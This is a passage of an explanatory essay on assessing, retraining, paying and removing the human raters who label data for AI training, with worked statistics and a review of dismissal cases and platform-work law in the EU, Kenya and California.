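Agreement between raters is even less useful for catching raters who use AI. If most of an item's raters copy their answers from the same chatbot, the few who judge it themselves will look like the worst raters, just as the careful rater did among colleagues who always picked the longer answer.

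### Timing and style as evidence

Research gives the reviewers on OpenAI's projects some reason to ignore automatic detectors. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024) tested both people and detectors on questionnaire answers and concluded that platforms can't rely on the detectors. A newer paper, *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that AI use shows in behaviour across all of someone's answers as well as in single ones, which fits the instruction to judge a person's overall pattern.

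Prolific instead monitors behaviour such as copying, pasting and switching between browser tabs. *Authenticity checks* reports a precision of 98.7% in the company's own tests, which means that 98.7% of the answers flagged involved AI. The check wrongly flagged 0.6% of honest answers. If both figures come from the same test, at least 31% of the test answers must have involved AI. Where AI use is rarer, a larger share of the flags will be wrong. If 5% of 1,000 answers involve AI, the check can correctly flag at most 50 and will wrongly flag about 6, so at least 10% of its flags are false. If only 1% involve AI, at least 37% of its flags are false.

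Raters may also trigger such a check more often than survey participants do. Someone giving an opinion in a survey rarely needs another tab, but a rater checking the maximum dose of a drug has to open one and may well paste the drug's name into it. When the work is choosing between two answers, a rater who copies a chatbot's choice also leaves no text for a reviewer to examine.

Timing and style can be combined, but the result depends heavily on the person. Suppose 5% of a project's 10,000 contractors use AI. Among those who use it, 60% produce work in a typical AI style and 70% work very fast, compared with 10% and 15% of the others. If the two clues are independent within each group, both will apply to 210 people who used AI and about 140 who didn't. If a reviewer removes everyone with both clues, about 40% of those removed won't have used AI.

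The evidence is much weaker against some honest people. For example, an experienced rater who learned formal English as a second language might be fast on 80% of her work and write in the suspicious style half the time. The two clues together would then leave the chance that she used AI at about 5%, the same as before anyone looked. These numbers are invented, and Cox gives no rate of false accusations, but any reviewer who applies one standard to everyone will make more mistakes about people like her.

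It is fairer to compare a rater's speed with her own earlier work. A rater who has taken about 14 minutes per task for three months and suddenly takes 3 deserves a closer look, but always having taken 4 is not in itself a reason for one. Even a sudden change may be innocent. She may have moved to easier tasks or switched off the timer while reading instructions, as a Mercor contractor told Dzieza he did.

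Style can also mislead because it shows how a rater wrote her explanation, not how she reached her judgement. A rater who compares two answers herself and then has a program correct her grammar may have broken the rules, but the choice is still her own. If she instead asks a chatbot which answer is better and clicks on that one, the developer gets the chatbot's preference. A developer that mainly wants human judgement should treat these cases differently and state clearly in its rules what help with language is allowed.

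Stronger evidence comes from gold items that popular chatbots get wrong and qualified people usually get right. Suppose a chatbot fails all ten such items and a careful rater would fail one in ten. A careful rater would then fail at least eight of the ten less than once in two million tests, so chance is a very unlikely explanation if a rater gives the chatbot's wrong answer on eight. The rater might still share a misconception with the chatbot, so a reviewer should ask her to explain a few of the answers before drawing a conclusion. The developer also has to keep replacing these items, because a chatbot may get them right after its next update.

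## Choosing between retraining, changing duties and removal

The rater discussed earlier scored 76% (38 of 50 gold items) in a pool where good raters are 85% accurate and poor ones 75%. The developer could retrain her, move her to other work, give her labels less weight or remove her. It should start with the steps that are cheapest and easiest to undo: check the test and the instructions, gather more evidence, find the cause, give her feedback, and retest her on new items. Any of these may make a harsher step unnecessary.

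This can take weeks, and she may produce bad labels during that time. Until it is done, the developer can have a second person label the same items, or keep her labels out of training. An early OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), trained on labels almost as soon as they arrived, so some of a poor worker's labels might already have gone into the reward model by the time quality checks identified the worker. The researchers planned to collect labels in batches in future, which leaves time to check them.

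### Checking the test and the instructions

Someone who didn't write the gold answers should first recheck the 12 items she missed. If two of those gold answers turn out to be wrong, her score rises to 80%. The checker should also review some of the items she got right, because she may have matched a wrong gold answer, and checking only her misses could never lower her score.

The instructions may also be at fault. In the 2019 project, labellers picked the best of four summaries. They were asked to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but their instructions didn't cover copying. The resulting model copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time when summarising news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, although the researchers had wanted a different kind of summary. Copied sentences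 are usually accurate and easy to spot, so the researchers suspected that some labellers had used copying as a shortcut.

Raters are often the first to see that something has gone wrong. In the same project, a bug reversed the training signal. The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller halt a training run, as Toyota's workers can stop the production line. A more modest version would be a button for reporting a faulty item.

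### Gathering more evidence with a sequential test

If the test and the instructions are sound, the developer needs to know whether the rater was merely unlucky. The sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, is an efficient way to find out. The developer weighs the evidence after every item and stops as soon as there is enough to decide.

The developer starts a running total at zero. After each gold item, it adds the logarithm of how much likelier that result is from a poor rater than from a good one:

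correct answer: ln(0.75 / 0.85) = −0.125

error: ln(0.25 / 0.15) = +0.511

The developer concludes that the rater is poor if the total reaches +2.94 and good if it reaches −2.94. Otherwise, the developer gives her another item. The limit of 2.94 is ln(0.95 / 0.05), which keeps the chance of each kind of mistake to about 5%.

The rater with 38 correct answers and 12 errors has a total of about +1.4, so the test should continue. Her total would pass the upper limit after four more errors in a row and reach the lower limit after 35 correct answers in a row. If the gold answers were wrong on two of the items marked as her errors, her total falls to +0.1, which is almost no evidence either way.

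The average length of the test is the average final total divided by the average change per item. A good rater's total changes by an average of 0.85 × (−0.125) + 0.15 × 0.511, or about −0.0298 per item. She finishes at −2.94 in 95% of tests and at +2.94 in the other 5%, an average of −2.65, so she needs about 2.65 / 0.0298 = 89 items on average. A poor rater's total rises by about 0.0338 per item, so she needs about 78. A test with a fixed number of items would need about 169 to make as few mistakes.

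Some tests will run much longer than average, so the developer should set a maximum in advance. Raters who are about 80% accurate take the longest, around 136 items on average, and pass about half the time. Misjudging them matters least, because their accuracy is close to the standard. The calculation assumes all items are about equally hard.

A 5% error rate may still be too high. In the pool of 180 good and 20 poor raters, the test would fail about 9 good raters and 19 poor ones, so almost a third of those who failed would be good. The developer can cut the risk for good raters to 1% by raising the upper limit to 4.55 and moving the lower one to −2.99. The test would then fail about 2 good raters and 19 poor ones, and would need an average of 98 items for a good rater and 123 for a poor one. This is nearly as accurate as pooling 300 items and takes less than half the testing.

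The lower risk matters even more if the developer starts a new test whenever someone passes. After four tests, a good rater has a 19% chance of having failed at least once if the risk is 5% per test, and a 4% chance if the risk is 1%.

### Finding the cause

Once the developer is fairly sure that a rater's accuracy is low, it has to find out why. It can ask her to explain some of her errors, compare her scores by subject and time of day, and give her a few similar items without a time limit.

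| What the developer finds | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Many careful raters miss the same items | Faulty items or unclear instructions | Correct them and rescore everyone |
| Her errors involve one rule, which she explains wrongly | Misunderstanding | Show her worked examples of that rule, then retest |
| She fails in one subject even without a time limit | Lack of knowledge | Give her other subjects |
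| Her accuracy drops late in a shift | Fatigue | Shorten the shift or vary the work |
| She misses easy items and contradicts herself on repeats | Low effort or too little time | Allow more time, or pay for accuracy |
| She nearly always prefers the longer answer | A habit | Have her judge accuracy separately, and test her on pairs where the shorter answer is better |
| She can recognise failures but flags too few | A threshold that is too high | Explain how costly a missed failure is |
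| She gets clear items right but often disagrees on contested ones | An honest minority view | None: keep her labels |
| She copies a chatbot or deliberately picks worse answers | Dishonesty | Hold back her labels, investigate, and remove her if the evidence confirms it |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluations that control for length when raters favour long answers, and fact-checking or expert labels when they favour fluent but wrong ones. If a rater's standards drift over time, it suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits. These remedies change the task or add a check, so none of them requires removing the rater.

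Raters also struggle when one question combines several qualities. Someone choosing the best of four summaries may have to weigh an inaccuracy in one against a missing topic in another. The researchers on the 2019 project found consistent labelling hard even for themselves, and suggested asking raters to describe a summary's problems or correct it. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still accept that each has found a real one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes another option, having raters judge an answer separately against each of several written rules.

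According to the same survey, labellers can become more accurate as they get used to a task and less careful as they grow tired or bored. A test in a rater's first week, or at the end of a long shift, could therefore understate how well she usually works.

The developer should tell the rater which items she got wrong and why the official answers are better, and let her dispute those answers. It then has to retire those items and retest her on new ones. It should restart the sequential test at zero, because her earlier answers reflect her accuracy before the feedback.

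### How well retraining works

The evidence on retraining is thin, and most of it comes from people who hadn't failed a test. OpenAI's early work is the best-known example of better management coinciding with better labels. After its 2019 project, OpenAI supervised labellers much more closely in a second one, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The researchers did many comparisons themselves before writing the instructions. New labellers received paid training. During it, they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later, 10–20% of each labeller's items came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show labellers where they had disagreed. Labellers could also ask questions in a chat room, at office hours or in video calls.

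Kaufmann and colleagues set the agreement rates of the two projects side by side. Labellers chose among four options in the first project and between two in the second, so the raw percentages aren't comparable. The last two columns below rescale them so that 0 means random choice and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Project | Researchers with each other | Labellers with researchers | Researchers, rescaled | Labellers, rescaled |
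|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, four options | about 60% | 38% or 46%, depending on the task | 0.47 | 0.17 or 0.28 |
| 2020, two options | 73% | 77% | 0.46 | 0.54 |

On this scale, researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, but labellers came much closer to the researchers in the second. Training may not have been the reason, because the second project also recruited different labellers, kept only those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement, and fired the worst performers. The 77% comes from one subset of the comparisons. Across all the training data, agreement was about 73%, or 0.46 on the rescaled measure, which is still well above the 2019 figures.

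Higher agreement with researchers doesn't guarantee better work either. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed poorly with their crowdworkers on average, and found that such agreement did not reliably indicate the quality of a conversation.

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested training more directly. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or from GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. Each worker judged five texts. Untrained workers were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. The researchers then recruited 1,170 new workers and gave them one of three short trainings:

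| Training | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Advice on what to look for, such as repetition and factual errors | 52% |
| Three practice texts, each followed by the answer and an explanation | 55% |
| Three practice pairs, one text by a person and one by the model, with explanations | 53% |

Only the practice texts produced a statistically significant improvement overall, and the improvement wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes separately. The untrained group came from an earlier round of the experiment, so differences between the rounds might explain part of the 5-point gain.

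The practice texts had a clearer effect on what people paid attention to. In a sample of the workers' reasons, the share about a text's content doubled from 25% to 50%, while comments on grammar and style became less common. Workers were focusing on more useful features but still usually couldn't tell the texts apart. However, the training lasted only a few minutes and the task may have been close to impossible, so the result is weak evidence about whether a longer course could teach someone a hate-speech policy.

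A more recent experiment by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had better results. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, they tried to teach people a particular rule for comparing two sequences of actions. In one of their examples, a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Under one rule, the better sequence is the one with more points so far, while under another it is the one with better driving decisions, even if those decisions haven't yet led to more points.

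After training, people closely followed whichever of these rules the researchers had taught them. In a follow-up with a new kind of task, people taught one of the rules no longer followed it. The researchers think applying it may have been too tiring. Rewording the question also helped, but only for some rules in some settings. It costs far less than training, so it is worth trying first.

This controlled study suggests that training can work when there is a clear rule to teach. It also gives a developer reason to retest people on the work they will do, rather than on more examples from the course. Such training suits raters who stand in for the designers, but it could defeat the purpose if the developer wants to learn what raters themselves prefer.

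None of these studies took raters who had failed a test and randomly chose which of them to retrain. The lowest scorers tend to score higher on a retest even without retraining, because of regression to the mean, so a developer will have to run that comparison itself to know whether its retraining works.

### Reweighting or reassigning

If the rater's accuracy is still low after retraining, her labels may still be useful. When raters make independent mistakes on two-option items, the best weight for the vote of a rater with accuracy *p* is ln(p / (1 − p)). The weight is 1.73 for a rater who is right 85% of the time, 1.10 for one who is right 75% of the time, and 0 for one who guesses. If two 75% raters agree and an 85% rater disagrees with them, the two are more likely to be right.

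In the second OpenAI project, researchers found that leaving out labellers with poor agreement didn't improve the reward model. They had already fired the worst performers, so this finding applies to moderately weak labellers, not to people who never read the summaries. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than dropping them. Combining three labellers' votes raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

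Reweighting doesn't work when only one reviewer reads a case, since there are no other votes to combine with hers. It also won't correct a habit that many raters share.

Reassignment makes more sense when a rater does well in one area, such as medical facts, and badly in another, such as hate speech. The developer should test her on any new duty first and monitor her pay, because a move to a queue with fewer or lower-paid tasks may feel much like removal to her.

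### When removal is worth the cost

Removing a rater makes sense when the expected harm of keeping her is greater than the expected cost of letting her go. Let *q* be the probability that she is a poor rater and *H* the harm she would do if she is. Let *L* be what the developer loses if she is in fact good, and *R* the cost of replacing her, which it pays either way. The developer should remove her if

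q × H > (1 − q) × L + R,

which is the same as

q > (L + R) / (H + L).

The following figures are invented. A poor rater of chat preferences makes 10 more errors per 100 labels than a good one. Over her next 10,000 labels, that is 1,000 extra errors, and if each costs $2 to offset with additional labels, *H* is $2,000. A poor safety reviewer catches 60% of failures, while a good one catches 80%. If 0.5% of her next 10,000 cases are failures, she will miss 10 more than a good reviewer would, and if each miss costs $5,000, *H* is $50,000.

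| | Chat preferences | Safety review |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of keeping a poor rater (*H*) | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| Loss if she is good (*L*) | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of replacing her (*R*) | $500 | $5,000 |
| Remove her if the chance that she is poor exceeds | 50% | 18% |

The developer uses the total from the sequential test to calculate *q*, the probability that a rater is poor. In a pool with one poor rater for every nine good ones, the odds that a rater is poor start at 1/9. The developer multiplies these odds by e raised to the power of the rater's total. The rater with a total of +1.4 has odds of about 0.44, or a 30% chance of being poor, and should keep her job rating chat answers. For a safety reviewer with the same 30% chance, the formula would favour removal, even though she is probably good.

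Before it does that, the developer should see whether it can reduce the harm. Suppose a second reviewer reads the same cases and catches 80% of the failures the first one misses. Together they would miss 4% of failures if the first reviewer is good and 8% if the first is poor. The extra misses from a poor first reviewer fall from 10 to 2, *H* falls to $10,000, and the threshold rises from 18% to 67%. The second reading costs money, but it also catches failures that a good reviewer would miss.

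More testing is often the best choice when *q* is near the threshold, since 50 more gold items usually cost much less than either mistake. The formula counts only the developer's costs, so it leaves out the income a good rater loses if she is removed, unless the developer includes it in *L*. Removal also avoids less harm if the replacement may be poor too.

### Paying for accuracy

If the cause is low effort, the developer can pay raters more for careful work. A pass-or-fail bonus pays a fixed amount to everyone who reaches a set score, while a linear bonus rises with every item the rater gets right. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues proved that, as the number of checked items grows, linear bonuses more quickly approach what a company could achieve if it could see exactly how careful each rater was.

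Suppose, for example, that a rater who is always careful gives the same answer on 95% of repeated items, and a rater who is careful 80% of the time does so on 86%. With 100 repeats, the company could pay $50 to anyone who repeats at least 85 of her answers, or it could pay $1.80 for every repeated answer beyond the 67th. Under either bonus, the always-careful rater would earn about $50 on average and the other about $34.

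Now suppose the always-careful rater becomes careful only 90% of the time. Under the pass-or-fail bonus, she still passes about 97% of the time and loses a little over $1 on average. Under the linear bonus, she loses about $8. The pass-or-fail bonus therefore gives her little reason to stay well above the passing mark.

A pass-or-fail bonus makes pay unpredictable for raters near the pass mark. For a rater who is careful 80% of the time, the pass-or-fail bonus typically varies by $23 around its average, while the linear bonus varies by only $6. Most people dislike unpredictable pay, so the company has to offer more to make the job equally attractive.

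Checking more items reduces this shortfall from the ideal, at a rate that depends on the type of bonus. With a linear bonus, the shortfall is proportional to 1/n, where *n* is the number of items checked, so going from 25 items to 100 would cut it to a quarter. With a pass-or-fail bonus, it shrinks more slowly, at the 1/√(n log n) rate already given for gold items. Liu and colleagues also proved that no other kind of bonus can improve on the 1/n rate.

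These results depend on how raters choose their effort and whether they care about variation in their pay. If a rater had only a few fixed levels of effort, such as careful or careless, a pass-or-fail bonus would approach the ideal much faster than a linear one. Liu and colleagues think it more natural that people can vary their care by small amounts, which seems right for someone who rates hundreds of answers a week. If a rater cared only about her average pay and not how much it varied, a linear bonus could reach the ideal with any number of items.

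The comparison is based on mathematics and simulations, and real raters may not respond as the model predicts. In the separate Prolific experiment on golden questions, Liu and colleagues offered everyone the same pass-or-fail bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made people more careful or whether a linear bonus would have worked better.

A bonus also rewards whatever the company measures. A rater can be consistent by always picking the longer answer, so it is safer to base pay on gold items that include good short answers. A bonus won't help a rater who is already trying hard but doesn't know the subject.

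### Fixed terms and rotation

Sometimes the developer can't score individuals accurately enough to use any of these remedies. A safety reviewer may see only five real failures in 1,000 cases, and seeded cases may not resemble the failures that matter most. The developer can still limit how much damage any one reviewer can do.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux points out that human overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. He draws on democratic theory to propose institutions designed for fallible overseers. Democracies hold scheduled elections whether or not anyone has proved that an official failed. A developer can similarly give its overseers fixed terms or move them regularly between queues.

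Suppose four reviewers each handle one queue. Three catch 80% of failures and the fourth catches 20%, but nobody knows which reviewer is the weak one. One kind of failure appears once a week, always in the same queue. If the reviewers keep their queues and the failure is in the weak reviewer's, the chance that it goes unnoticed for four weeks is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the failure is equally likely to be in any of the four queues, the average chance is about 10%. If the reviewers rotate through the queues weekly, each sees the failure once, and the chance that all four miss it is 0.8 × 0.2³, or 0.6%.

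Rotation helps the team catch failures that recur, because the weak reviewer is never the only person to see them. It doesn't help with a failure that happens once and causes serious harm straight away, because the team catches 65% of individual failures with or without rotation. Reviewers also lose some of the knowledge they build up by staying with one kind of case.

With fixed terms, everyone leaves the role after, say, a year, so nobody has to prove that a reviewer is weak, and no reviewer has to defend a noisy score. Fixed terms also remove reviewers who have grown too close to the team whose system they check. But if nine in ten reviewers are good, the developer loses nine good reviewers for every poor one it removes. That is hard to justify for ordinary rating, where gold items can identify most poor raters without the loss of so many good ones. Fixed terms make more sense for a few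 overseers with a lot of power, especially if they can move to other work when their terms end. The developer can stagger the terms so that experienced reviewers are always there to train new ones.

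## Removing a rater fairly and lawfully

When a developer decides to remove a rater, it must settle how much notice to give, what reasons to state, who will hear her objections and what happens to her pay. In the best-documented cases, companies gave raters little notice and few reasons.

### xAI and GlobalLogic

In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI cut at least 500 people from the team that labelled data for its chatbot, Grok. On a Thursday night, xAI told the team to prepare for a reorganisation. A company-wide announcement told some of them to pause their work and finish a series of tests by Friday morning, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff*. xAI said the tests would determine people's future roles. They covered science, coding, finance and medicine, as well as Grok's personality and red-teaming, which means trying to provoke harmful answers.

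xAI dismissed annotators by email on the evening of Friday 12 September, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. They lost access to its systems immediately, but xAI said it would pay them until their contracts ended, or until 30 November at the latest. Gulf News' *Elon Musk's xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up* describes screenshots showing that the annotators' Slack channel shrank from 1,500 members to just over 1,000.

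When Reuters asked for comment, xAI pointed to a post saying it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. In internal emails described by The Decoder, xAI also presented the cuts as a move away from generalists. If that was the reason, a generalist could have done well on the tests and still lost her job. A company that does use tests to decide who stays should announce the pass mark and the remaining jobs beforehand. It should also allow a retest, since many good raters will fail a single short test by chance.

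GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 of its Google raters in at least two rounds in August 2025. One of them, Andrew Lauzon, learned by email on 15 August that his contract had ended. When he asked why, he was told it was a "ramp-down", according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Lays Off Over 200 Contractors Working On Gemini And AI Overviews*. The term refers to a reduction in available work, not to the quality of anyone's ratings.

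Some of the raters believe GlobalLogic was punishing them for complaining about pay and conditions. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* reports that two of them filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to organise. Google replied that GlobalLogic is responsible for its employees' working conditions. Fortune (2025) reports an earlier complaint alleging that GlobalLogic fired a task lead, Ricardo Levario, for raising pay issues.

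These are allegations, and even if they are true, a ramp-down could be real, because a company that needs fewer people can choose to dismiss the ones who complained. Comparing dismissal rates can help test whether it did. Suppose a company dismisses 200 of its 1,700 raters, and 60 of the 1,700 had complained about pay. If complaining made no difference, about 7 of the 60 would lose their jobs. If 30 do, the company needs a good explanation. Its best defence would be a selection rule written before it looked at names, and the scores it used.

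### Suspensions without explanations

Crowdwork platforms can end a rater's work without a formal dismissal by closing their account. In a survey of American data workers by the Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those workers received no pay during the suspension. Half of respondents said their employer's metrics for staying in good standing were somewhat unclear, and another 36% said they were very unclear. The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted those with grievances, so the true rates could be lower.

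One former worker at Outlier, Scale AI's platform, logged in to find their account suspended for "violating community guidelines". Support sent what looked like an automated template. Three months later, a manager whom the worker had messaged to say goodbye got the account reopened. The worker concluded that an automatic flag had been the only reason for the suspension. Another worker described a man who had close to $1,000 in his account when it was suspended and waited two years to get it back.

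Appeals against individual scores can be just as weak. In another account from Outlier, a non-expert marked down a business expert's answer. The expert said managers often preferred not to handle such appeals and told people to raise their average by doing more good work. The rater then has to make up for the reviewer's mistake. If a platform requires 95% of tasks to pass and a reviewer wrongly rejects one of a rater's first ten, she needs ten more passes in a row to reach 95%.

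There is no good figure for how often platforms suspend AI raters by mistake, but other app-based work provides a rough warning. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Texas survey in which an algorithm had deactivated nearly a third of workers, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared. Delivery and driving apps check for different kinds of misconduct, so the rate for raters could be higher or lower.

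### When the supplier loses the contract

On 16 April 2026, the outsourcing firm Sama announced 1,108 redundancies after Meta gave notice that it would stop using Sama's Nairobi office. Sama said it had tried to persuade Meta to stay and was following Section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, which governs redundancy (Kimani, 2026, *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*).

Meta and Sama disagree about why their contract ended. Meta said that Sama didn't meet its standards, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. Sama replied that "at no point were we notified of any failure to meet those standards", according to NDTV. Less than two months earlier, Sama workers had told two Swedish newspapers that they had seen people having sex and using the toilet in footage from Meta's smart glasses. A Kenyan workers' organisation alleges that Meta ended the contract because the workers spoke out, and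 Meta hasn't addressed that allegation.

A Sama worker whom Arends interviewed under the pseudonym "Grace" said Meta had emptied the work queues by about midnight on the day the story came out. The timing fits the allegation, but Meta could also have stopped the work to limit a privacy problem.

Even if Sama's work did fall short, that doesn't show that any particular rater performed poorly, and Kenyan law treats redundancy differently from dismissal for poor work. In a redundancy, the employer must give at least a month's notice, consider seniority, skill, ability and reliability when choosing who leaves, and pay at least 15 days' wages for each full year of service. Grace had worked at Sama for over a decade and earned 30,000 shillings (about $230) a month, so ten years' service would entitle her to roughly five months' pay. She told Arends that Sama had offered only counselling, though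 she may have meant in addition to what the law requires.

Raters who lose their jobs this way should get a written statement saying that the reason was a lost contract. They may need it more than most workers, because confidentiality agreements often prevent them from describing their work to the next employer. One worker in the American survey complained that these agreements hurt people's résumés.

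### The EU's rules on platform work

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, contains the most detailed rules on removing people who work through platforms. Software may flag a rater, but a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close her account. The platform must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and must also do so if it refuses to pay for work.

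She can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise written reply. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that isn't possible, compensate her.

These rules protect self-employed people as well as employees. They also cover work done entirely online, if the person does it in the EU and the platform uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. A contractor in Vilnius who compares chatbot answers on a crowdwork platform should therefore qualify. The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) warns companies against the common misconception that only delivery and transport apps are affected. Firms that organise work through a third party's automated systems may be covered too.

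Long supply chains in AI rating make it harder to establish which company is responsible for a worker's rights. The directive presumes that a worker is an employee of the platform if the platform directs and controls her work. It deals with intermediaries separately and leaves much of the detail to each country. Poland's draft law extends the presumption of employment to intermediaries, so a rater hired through a staffing firm could have a stronger case there than elsewhere.

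Most countries have yet to put the directive into national law. The deadline was 2 December 2026, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

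The delay matters to individual raters because people generally can't enforce an EU directive against a private company until their own country has passed a law to implement it. The European Commission can take late countries to court, which can impose large fines, but these don't restore a rater's account. Germany had to pay €34 million over an earlier directive, on whistle-blowers.

### Data protection law and California

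Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies in every member state. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects. It protects contractors as well as employees. One exception covers automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, but the company must still let the person have a human intervene, give her side and contest the result.

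A company can't avoid Article 22 by having someone approve automated decisions without reviewing them. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber's staff had little more than a symbolic role in closing some drivers' accounts. The same year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning may apply to a rater's accuracy score when a manager removes everyone below the cut-off without looking at their work. If the manager reads the work and can overrule the score, Article 22 probably doesn't apply, though the directive's requirements for reasons and review would still apply.

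In the United States, a rater's legal protection depends much more on whether she is an employee. Most employers can dismiss an employee without giving a reason, as long as they don't have an illegal one, such as her race or her efforts to organise colleagues. Independent contractors, about a fifth of the people in a Communications Workers of America survey, lack many of even these protections.

In the survey, 34% of respondents reported a disability, but only 3 of the 42 people counted had an accommodation at work. If a disability slows an employee down, a US employer may have to consider adjusting her time limit before dismissing her for being slow, but a platform generally has no such duty to a contractor.

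Some raters classified as contractors may legally be employees. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included misclassification, according to bianet, although the settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true.

California's law of September 2026 is aimed at firing decisions that AI makes alone. It protects a freelance rater only if its definition of a worker includes contractors, which she would need to check first. From January 2027, the state's privacy regulations explicitly cover automated decisions about both employment and independent contracting, including suspension and termination. A business must tell people about the system. It must also generally let them opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision. The rules apply mainly to larger businesses, and only where software replaces or substantially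 replaces human judgement.

The table applies these rules to four contractors who do the same work on the same large crowdwork platform, which closes accounts automatically when scores fall too low.

| Contractor's location | Platform Work Directive | GDPR, Article 22 | California's privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germany | Not until Germany implements it | Yes | No |
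| California | No | Usually no | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Kenya | No | Usually no | No |

The contractor in Kenya has some protection, because Kenya's data protection law has a rule similar to Article 22. But a developer that gives each contractor only what local law requires will treat people with the same score very differently. Offering everyone human review and written reasons would be simpler and fairer.

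### Voluntary standards

Fairwork, a research project that scores platforms on how they treat workers, asks online platforms to pay for all completed work and to let workers reach a human and appeal against low ratings, refused payments and closed accounts. These standards cover contractors everywhere, but they are voluntary, and the only penalty for ignoring them is a low score. Human Rights Watch notes that when Fairwork assessed seven major platforms in Germany, only one could show that its workers earned the minimum wage after expenses.

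Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, wrote guidelines for developers who buy data work. The guidelines recommend running a small pilot first, checking the instructions, and setting up clear ways for workers to communicate with the people in charge. These steps should prevent some appeals. If a pilot shows that most careful raters misread a rule, the developer can rewrite the rule before anyone loses work over it.

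### Giving reasons without giving away the test

Platforms have a legitimate reason to say little about why they removed someone. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, said that platforms withhold the reasons for suspensions to hinder scammers. If a platform showed every removed rater the gold items she had missed, one person could open ten accounts, guess on 60 two-option gold items in each, and learn the right answers to the 300 or so she missed.

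Pawloski objects that this punishes honest people to stop dishonest ones: "we deserve to be told why we are losing our livelihood." Honest raters also need reasons so they can find mistakes. A rater who knows only that she failed can't point out that a gold answer is out of date.

In a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data, but that the questions are not. In 2025, it ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles behind an automated decision in terms the person affected can understand. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

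A platform can usually explain a low score without showing any current test item. For example, it could write: "You answered 60 test items in June, and 41 of your answers (68%) matched ours. The pass mark was 80%. Of your 19 errors, 14 involved the rule on quoting hateful language." The rater then knows what to dispute. If she had received an old version of that rule, she can send it in as evidence.

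The platform can add a few retired items that test the same rule. It might even show her all 19. If three experts each spend five minutes replacing an item, replacing all of them would take almost five hours of expert time, which is practical for an occasional disputed case but not for every failed account.

**An independent second reviewer.** A second reviewer has to check the items that the rater can't see. This reviewer should be able to see everything, should not report to the manager who made the first decision, and should have the power to reverse it. She should also judge the work before seeing the first verdict, because Benk and Miller found that a recommendation can shift a reviewer's threshold. If two reviewers each wrongly uphold a removal 10% of the time and judge independently, both will do so in 1% of cases, but the figure stays at 10% if the second follows the first.

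Such reviews can pay for themselves. In the earlier example of chat preferences, removing a good rater cost the developer $1,000 in lost value and $500 to replace her. At $60 each, reviews are worthwhile for the developer if they correctly save more than one rater in 25. This doesn't count the benefit to the rater, who keeps her income.

**Suspected cheating.** Disclosing reasons is riskier when cheating is suspected, because it can teach people how to avoid detection. OpenAI's suppliers, for example, forbid reviewers to explain why they suspect AI use. But a platform can show a rater which of her submissions it doubts without revealing how it picked them, and ask her to explain her reasoning on a few. The second reviewer can see the full evidence and ask her specific questions. This gives a rater who did the work herself a fair chance to show it, although someone with a poor memory or weak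 spoken English may still make a bad impression.

**Paying for work done.** A platform that is allowed to refuse payment for work but keep the labels has a financial reason to reject good work. It should pay for everything the rater completed except the particular tasks on which it has established fraud. While a case is open, it can keep her labels out of training without stopping her pay.

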